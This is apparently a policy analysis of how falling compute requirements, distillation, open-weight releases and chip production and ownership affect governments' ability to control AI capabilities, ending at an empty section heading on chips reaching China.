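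Scaling laws have a different weakness, which is that Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation assumes every laboratory has equally good algorithms on a given date. This is plainly untrue, and *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how it could distort the result. If Anthropic has better algorithms than xAI, it can release the better model without scaling up as far, so it has less reason to spend on a huge run. If many developers behave like this, large runs look less useful than they are. The equation then underestimates the effect of scale and attributes the remaining improvement to the passage of time, so g comes out too high. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also tend to run the largest projects, g comes out too low.

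Whitfill simulated both cases with a true improvement of 45% a year. The estimated improvement was 93% when the correlation between a laboratory's quality and its scale was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The main clue to which case is real is the exponent β, which measures how much additional data helps. Its value was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Underestimating β by a factor of nine inflates the estimated rate of progress by about the same factor.

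Taken literally, that correction would turn 2.7-fold a year into about 12% a year. This is hard to believe, because Gundlach's contest shows much faster gains even with data and model size fixed. Whitfill also calls it a first-pass estimate, and the two exponents may differ for other reasons. The underlying objection is still a good one, and Anson Ho concedes that it is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the 2024 paper. Newer studies partly avoid the problem. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates the return to compute within model families that share a recipe, and gets 6-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues estimate each major company's efficiency separately, and get about 3.5-fold a year. Estimated progress therefore remains rapid after allowing for differences between laboratories.

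Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress if developers train models specifically to do well on them. The *Rosetta Stone* paper checked for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading companies publicly report scores with other benchmarks. Models did slightly better on the reported ones, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, but the difference could have been chance. Scher raises a related concern about the ten-benchmark index, which includes tasks that require using software tools. Almost nobody trained models to do that in 2023, so older models look worse than they were at the tasks they were built for.

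There is better evidence that progress is uneven across skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores achievable with a given amount of first-stage training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from older models still described newer ones well, but in mathematics, newer models kept exceeding them. Mertens and colleagues similarly found that shared methods cut the compute needed for a given score 11-fold on hard mathematics problems, compared with 7.5-fold on general knowledge and reasoning. The stable limits are hard to reconcile with a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed for every skill, although limits would also look stable on benchmarks where models already score near the maximum.

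Later training stages make some estimates too low and others too high. After the first stage, developers refine a model, for instance by rewarding it for working through problems correctly, but few publish how much compute this takes. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate leaves out the resulting gains, so it is too low as a measure of overall progress. Anson Ho cites an Epoch estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold improvement on some benchmarks. Other studies include the gains but not the extra compute, so their estimates are too high. Scher thinks the missing compute is less than a tenth of the first-stage total for most models in the data, though not for Grok 4.

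Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which implies that the training compute needed fell about 40-fold a year. Because one company built both models, differences between laboratories can't explain the fall. But the newer model writes much longer answers and costs more to run on the index, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead. Scher argues that this matters little for catastrophic risks, because running a model on a single task is cheap compared with what a serious attacker could spend. In one study Scher cites, AI agents developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. The argument is reasonable for attacks that need a few successful attempts, but weaker for work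 that takes many copies of a model running for months.

### Better algorithms or better data?

Anson Ho tests the tenfold guess by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If g had been 10 throughout, training methods would have become about a million times more efficient. The two models don't look that different. Both are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models since 2018, although V3 uses only part of its network for each word and has a newer version of the mechanism that relates words to one another. Over the same period, a g of 3 would imply a gain of about 700-fold, and Gundlach's 1.6 a gain of about 17-fold.

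The figure of 10 may describe only the last few years. Ho thinks progress may have sped up as developers put more work into the later stages of training. Some of the measured gain may also come from a few techniques that save more compute as training runs grow. But Ho's main explanation is better data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter their text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use stronger models to generate material for weaker ones. They spend billions of dollars a year on this, which suggests that it helps.

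In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and a correction to how developers balance model size against data, total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a recent open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that 6-fold of this came from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from better use of the chips and 8-fold from better data. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, but the total is an actual cost reduction and limits how fast progress can have been at this small scale. Excluding the estimated gains from hardware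 and chip use leaves a 40-fold reduction, or about 1.7-fold a year.

Gundlach is less sure that data accounts for so much of the gain. When other developers reproduced GPT-2 using carefully selected educational text, they needed between a tenth and a third as much training. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by going over a small dataset many times, which wastes compute, while the newer projects had enough text to use each document only once. Gundlach thinks text quality accounts for only a two- to fourfold gain, and better use of data for the rest. The gain also depends on the test, since educational text resembles the questions on some benchmarks more than others. Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation can't separate better text from better use of text, because both show up as a larger effective amount of data.

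Insiders' estimates don't resolve it either. Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the connections between them may slow them down, and its engineers then have to restore the lost speed. An outsider who already counts the extra chips at full speed shouldn't also count the restored speed as a gain in efficiency.

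The distinction matters to governments because private data spreads less easily than a published algorithm. A collection of expert-written problems stays with its owner unless somebody leaks or sells it, and a follower may have to pay for its own. If progress comes mainly from that kind of data, money could remain an obstacle for followers after compute stops being one. Data generated by a stronger model is much easier to get, at least when the model is open-weight or the public can buy access to it. But researchers usually leave out the compute that went into the stronger model, so they understate the compute behind the follower's model. The follower can train with fewer chips only because somebody else has already done the larger run.

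### The rate that matters to a regulator

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once someone has demonstrated it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods improve the best models, given how much compute their developers have. People who forecast when more powerful AI will arrive mostly need the rate of frontier progress. A regulator who wants to know how long a compute control will keep a known capability out of reach needs the catch-up rate.

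The two rates can be very different. In Mertens and colleagues' data, compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance of the best models. The compute behind the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which alone could explain the whole improvement. But better methods cut the compute needed for a modest score by a factor of 50 or more. Catch-up is probably faster because followers know the goal is achievable, often know roughly how the leader did it, and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. The first developer to reach a capability level may also have used far more compute than it needed, as xAI seems to have done with Grok 4.

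This is a reason to give the lines more weight than their noise would otherwise justify. They measure catch-up directly, while the 2024 scaling law describes average progress on next-word prediction and Gundlach's contest excludes most of what followers do. The better lines suggest a rate of around 10. But lines cannot show how fast the requirement will fall for a capability that only one company has so far. The early part of the fall may be unusually steep if the first model used more compute than necessary.

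A line also tracks the most efficient developer at the time, and most developers are well behind. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some companies get up to 61 times more from the same compute than others. Within a single company, the more efficient models get about 40 times more from their compute than the less efficient ones. At g = 10, a developer 40 times less efficient than the record-holder reaches the same capability with the same chips about 19 months later. A group working in secret without experienced staff could easily be that far behind. A regulator worried about a well-funded state laboratory should assume a much shorter delay.

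If the compute requirement falls by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, which is Anson Ho's range, the hundredfold fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP would take anywhere from 14 months to 6.6 years. The estimates behind that range cover image recognition, next-word prediction or broad mixtures of tests, and none isolates a dangerous skill. The gains in mathematics suggest the requirement falls faster for skills that developers deliberately pursue. Most companies have little reason to make their models better at designing pathogens, so the requirement for that skill might fall more slowly than average until somebody starts working on it.

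## Do efficiency gains let developers with less compute catch up?

Efficiency gains help a small developer only if it has access to the new methods, and some of those methods save much more compute on large training runs than on small ones. Still, companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed within about three to seven months of the frontier on most measures, without clearly overtaking it. This is probably partly because they copy the leaders and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. When one of these companies publishes a model's weights, everyone else gets the model's capabilities without having to train one.

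### Gains that grow with scale

Most estimates treat an efficiency gain as a fixed multiplier, so a method that halves the compute needed for a small model also halves it for a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They wanted to identify the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 equation implies for 2012 to 2023.

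The researchers started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million weights, undid one improvement at a time (an ablation), and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Undoing the change to where each layer rescales its numbers had the largest effect, increasing the compute needed 1.87-fold. Going back to an older rule for adjusting the weights increased it 1.67-fold, and going back to an older way of marking word order increased it 1.44-fold. Changing how the learning rate varies during training changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

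Multiplying the individual gains predicts a total of 21.7-fold, including the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. But when the team compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the difference was only 7.9-fold. They suggest that putting one old component back into a modern model may exaggerate how much that component has improved, because it doesn't fit the parts around it, just as a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T. Including published estimates for three things they didn't test, one of them better data, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

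The missing gains may appear only in larger runs. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve to each design:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

L is the loss, C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 (the ablation result again) and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. On these curves, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. A transformer without the later refinements had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so those refinements seem to save a similar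 share of compute at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. An influential 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into the model, and a 2022 correction recommended dividing it about equally. The team calculated the savings from this correction without running an experiment. The savings are 3.7-fold for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, and increase for larger runs.

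Extending the fitted curves to the same size gives a further 352-fold saving from the move to transformers. Everything else the paper counts adds 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, the paper compares their shares on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total:

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Developers who trained small models benefited much less from these efficiency gains. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total efficiency gain over the whole period could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring to chips in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most compute.

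The 2023 figure is an extrapolation to runs more than ten thousand times larger than the experiments, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder way of making the same change gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total. But it also assumes that the LSTMs were scaled up well, and few researchers have ever worked out how best to do that. The study is good evidence that one historic change favoured large runs, but it stops in 2023, before reasoning models, and is weak evidence that today's improvements do the same.

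Even a gain that favours the largest developers can help others catch up with an older capability. Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. The leader's advantage in effective compute, meaning the compute an LSTM would need to match each developer's results, widens from tenfold to about 24-fold. But at 2017 levels of compute, the switch multiplies the leader's effective compute by about 77 and the follower's by 30, so the follower easily passes the leader's earlier level. Scale-dependent gains therefore help a government that wants to keep the leader ahead, but not one that wants to keep the older capability scarce.

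### Inventing, copying and distilling

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho considers how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up. Many Chinese developers and many companies that publish their models' weights are in this position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A new method helps companies with less compute catch up only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

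Followers can try to invent better methods. Having less compute encourages them to, and DeepSeek has devised several techniques that save compute. A company with smaller training runs also loses less when an unusual idea fails. However, testing a new method often takes a lot of compute, and AI companies already use most of their compute for experiments. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and Ho sees no reason to expect followers to now innovate much faster than the leaders.

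Copying looks more promising, and DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case. OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It speculatively guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, assuming that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and used little compute for the later stages. If that is right, DeepSeek got close to o1 with a tenth of the compute. In biology, academics who knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2 built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It used about half the compute and scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

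Ho still doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. A follower that learned a method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. Leaders can copy too, especially from developers who publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be unnecessary if copying gave them methods that worked straight away.

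Distillation helps followers more, because the leader has no stronger model whose outputs it could train on. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in this way. That is a lot, considering that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1 into a series of smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI lists their scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

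| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-weight model does almost as well as the one more than twice its size. The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but scores nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME, and on GPQA it does only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The smaller models can also take a lot of compute to train from scratch. According to Epoch AI, training the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 had already taken 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 40% of R1's total.

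How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. It cut the first-stage compute needed for a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude, but only several-fold for GPQA. Ho weakly guesses that it cuts compute several-fold for a broad set of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Distilled models often do worse at recalling facts, and developers probably also need their own large-scale trial-and-error training to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. But Ho expects much bigger savings for developers who want only a narrow capability. This could matter because a regulator may worry most about a single dangerous skill.

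Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, roughly matched GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute, less than six months after GPT-5's release. In Epoch AI's data, K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scores 148 on the index of model capabilities, while GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 150. The margins of error on the two scores overlap. K2.5 also scored about the same as Grok 4 with slightly more than a hundredth of its estimated compute, though Grok 4's training was unusually inefficient.

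### How far behind are the followers?

Several groups have measured the gap in time by finding the age of the leading model whose score a follower has matched. The research group Epoch AI collects its own results in *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute looked at hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis compared models on the tasks that mattered most at the time in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

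| Source | Who trails whom | Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, US models | Capabilities index | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight, closed | Capabilities index | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight, closed | Hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight, closed | Coding, research and office tasks | August 2026 | 4.8–6 months |
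| Epoch AI | Open-weight, closed | Hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Best open-weight, closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best US open-weight, closed | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch AI's data support a lag of anywhere from four to seven months, depending on small choices of method. The four-month average counts a follower as caught up unless the leading model is significantly better. If the follower has to score higher outright, the average rises to six months. The gap in scores was 8 points, which equals about seven months of progress because the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year.

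The Chinese and open-weight comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The longest Chinese lag in Epoch AI's data was the 14 months it took a Chinese model to pass GPT-4.

A lag also grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, although the model had not changed. It had looked even closer at launch on another index from the same testing firm, where Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three leading closed models at 53.

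It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight developers have caught up about twice as fast in each new era of language models, though this trend covers only three eras. They needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and 4.8 to 6 months to match the first models that worked well as agents. AISI also found a narrower gap in hacking than the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the average gap has grown slightly, from three months to four. And Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in 2024, about as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was more than two years later.

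Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek's R1 was depend heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind at its release, counting from the day OpenAI previewed o1. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 fell short of that preview, and DeepSeek matched it only with an updated version in May 2025.

### What a lag can't show

By the lag formula used earlier, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal access to new methods should trail by about 7 to 10 months. A four-month lag would fit a compute gap of only about 2.5-fold to 4-fold. The shorter lag could mean that copying and distillation make up for part of a tenfold gap, but it could also mean that the benchmarks overstate the followers' capabilities.

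There is some evidence that efficiency gains let developers with less compute catch up. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, but SemiAnalysis's own staff still prefer Fable for daily work, which they credit partly to the software Anthropic has built around the model. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI thinks this may be because their developers tune them more aggressively to public benchmarks.

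Public releases also reveal the leaders' capabilities late. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Followers have internal delays too, so adding these periods to the lag in full would overstate it. But the leading companies may have had a capability for months before the public comparison starts, and the comparison leaves out models that developers never release.

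All of these lags measure how long ago the leaders reached the level that followers have reached now. Followers could take quite a different amount of time to reach today's frontier. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched closed models from February, four months earlier, on short hacking tasks. But in April, two closed models had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and the four-month lag is weak evidence of how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed US models.

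Above all, catching up can be expensive even when the lag is short. The followers in these comparisons are companies with large budgets, and the cost of a final training run leaves out all their experiments. Kimi K2.5's final run alone would have taken the 16 H100s in the earlier example about 29 years, which puts it far beyond a small group. Moonshot's short lag is therefore very weak evidence of how soon a criminal group could train such a model.

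The lag could also grow if the leaders increase their spending faster than other developers can. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and chip export rules make it hard for Chinese companies to match that. Ho thinks the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run. Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that closed developers could also pull ahead by training models directly on feedback from their many users.

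### Downloading instead of training

Most people who want a capability don't need to train a model if they can download one, so capabilities can spread much faster than the compute needed to train them falls. At g = 10, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would still take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, or roughly 160 years on 16 H100s. If someone publishes a model with that capability during those six months, nobody else has to train one.

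Releasing a model's weights is also permanent. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model loses these options, because people can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model without being monitored.

Running the largest models still takes a lot of hardware. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 18 H100s. That is still tiny next to a training cluster, and users can rent the chips or pay a hosting company. Moonshot, K3's developer, ran short of computing power itself. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that it stopped taking new subscriptions three days after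 unveiling K3. By releasing the weights, Moonshot could let other companies serve the model on their own chips. An open release thus lets a developer with little compute reach far more users than it could serve itself.

Using such a model for an attack can be cheap. An AISI test gave models 100 million tokens to break into a simulated company network. It cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

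Smaller models bring older frontier capabilities to ordinary computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming processor costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-weight model from LG AI Research scored 74% on GPQA in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and the distilled versions of R1 lost more on some tests than on others. The finding is also more than a year old, and it covers general tests of knowledge and reasoning, not long tasks such as breaking into a network. Still, it suggests that regulators can't assume people will need a large cluster to use a capability much more than a year after it first appears.

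Control over training compute can still affect who can make such a release. Only a few companies can train a model near the frontier, and whether they publish it is a business decision that they sometimes reverse. Ho notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1, while Alibaba keeps its best models closed and Meta has wavered. A government could considerably delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but only if it had influence over every one of these companies, since a single release is enough to spread it.

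## Is control over AI chips weakening as well?

Falling compute requirements would matter less if governments could keep track of nearly every advanced chip. The argument that compute governance is losing leverage assumes they can't, because chips spread to more owners and countries each year, but this is only partly true. A few firms still control most steps in making an AI chip, and the largest American owners hold a growing share of the chips in use. But the world's stock of AI compute has been roughly tripling every year, so other owners can have far more chips than before even as their share shrinks.

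Concentrated production makes it easier to control who gets new chips, and concentrated ownership means a regulator has fewer companies to deal with. But neither limits the absolute amount of compute outside monitored sites, which determines what someone could train in secret.

### From design to finished chip

Nvidia designs most AI chips. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the American think tank IAPS, put Nvidia's market share at 80–95% in 2025. That share may be lower now, because Google's own chips are selling quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s between July and September 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

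Nvidia and Google both send their chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which makes about 90% of the most advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. TSMC prints the finest circuits on these dies with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

A logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and moves it in and out of the die fast enough to keep the die busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the logic die. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory, not logic dies, limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025.

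Barnett considers it much easier to track new chips at these few firms than to track chips already sold, and notes that new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. However, most of these firms are outside the United States, so American leverage depends on cooperation from allies or on US rules that cover foreign products made with American technology.

### What China can make

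Chinese firms can now do every step in producing AI chips except EUV lithography, but at lower quality and in smaller volumes. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips. Its main foundry, SMIC, uses older lithography machines to make 7-nanometre-class dies, a type TSMC introduced in 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report* describes high costs and low yields, meaning many dies are defective.

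In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Less than a tenth of that capacity could produce over a million AI dies. Memory was the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

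Huawei seems to have done much better than that. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis's forecast assumed no foreign memory, and the newer estimate covers a different mix of chips, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, a fivefold difference within a year is a reason to be wary of any forecast of Chinese production.

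Even 1.5 million chips is only a quarter of Nvidia's output, and each chip is much weaker. Huawei's 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of Nvidia's 2022 H100. Huawei will therefore produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also puts Huawei's compute at under 4% of Nvidia's, and says this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

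Huawei plans to compensate for its weaker dies by putting more silicon in each chip, tuning its designs for the low-precision arithmetic that frontier models use, and linking 8,192 chips into one system, compared with Nvidia's 72. It also plans to stack logic dies from 2030, though Nvidia may do this two years earlier. Somala and Bye don't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and think Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until then.

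Huawei's output would still grow enormously if it stayed four years behind Nvidia. In 2030 it would make about as much compute as Nvidia makes in 2026. On these figures, that is close to 20 million H100-equivalents in one year, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. All of it would come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies can slow down but can't inspect.

### Who has the chips

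The figure of 20 million comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026), which estimates that Google owned the equivalent of 5 million H100s, about a quarter of the world's AI compute. By July 2026 the total was probably around 44 million H100 equivalents. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 of the largest data centres, some still under construction, had a capacity of about 12 million H100 equivalents, or 27% of the total. These totals are consistent with *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson), which finds growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth may be slowing a little. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the compute sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

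The table combines Epoch AI's estimates by owner and by country with the more recent figures that 何 and Liang report.

| Owner or location | Share of AI compute | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| In the United States | 72% | Acquired since 2022 |
| In the United States | 78% | Acquired January–June 2026 |
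| In China | About 10% | Acquired since 2022 |
| Just over 60 of the largest data centres | 27% | July 2026 |

Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI finds that the five American companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. All of them except Meta rent some of their chips to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

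The two figures for China differ mainly because the 5% leaves out smuggled chips, which may add another 3%, and covers an earlier period. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but a much smaller share of computing power because it relies on weaker chips.

AI chips are less concentrated by site than by owner. The sites in Liang's report contain only about a quarter of the world's AI compute, whereas Barnett's description suggested that such sites contain most of it. Epoch may have missed some large sites, and a few hundred more sites might contain most of the remaining compute. Even so, inspectors who covered only the giant sites would miss most of the world's AI compute.

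### Why the untracked amount can grow anyway

The share of compute outside the five largest owners fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025. If total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, it rose about eightfold over those 21 months, so the amount outside the five companies still grew about sixfold. Most of that compute isn't hidden (xAI's data centres, for example, are visible from space). But a regulator that relied on the five companies' cooperation would have had to find about six times as much compute elsewhere.

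If inspectors could track 99% of the world's AI compute, far more than any government can track today, they would still miss 440,000 of the 44 million H100-equivalents. A three-month training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 40,000 H100s, so the untracked chips could in theory support eleven such runs at once. In practice, the chips would be scattered among many owners, and no single owner might have enough. But training across many sites has become more feasible, which weakens rules built around large clusters.

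Efficiency gains multiply what untracked chips can do. If the untracked share stays at 1% while the total grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of times the untracked chips could produce a given capability grows by a factor of 3.3 × g a year, which is about tenfold at g = 3 and 33-fold at g = 10. To prevent any increase, inspectors would have to cut the share they miss by the same factor every year.

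The untracked share of chips could also rise just when governments decide to act. Barnett points out that a state expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI development might stockpile chips beforehand. States may also refuse to let rivals inspect military data centres, even if they contain nothing forbidden.

### Export controls as a test

The US attempt to keep advanced chips from China is the best test of whether governments can control chips in practice. The earliest controls covered chipmaking equipment and particular companies, such as Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted advanced AI chips in general, and a year later it tightened those limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). At the end of 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls on chipmaking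 equipment and added high-bandwidth memory.

The US has since both tightened and loosened its chip controls. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced worldwide licensing for AI chips and a control on the weights of some closed models, but four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. In April 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The US lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

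In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay below half the volume shipped to US customers. The change opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200, which CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls far better for training than any other chip available in China. Shipments then stalled while US and Chinese approvals remained uncertain. The controls have changed so often that it is hard to attribute any outcome to one version of them.

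### Chips that reached China anyway

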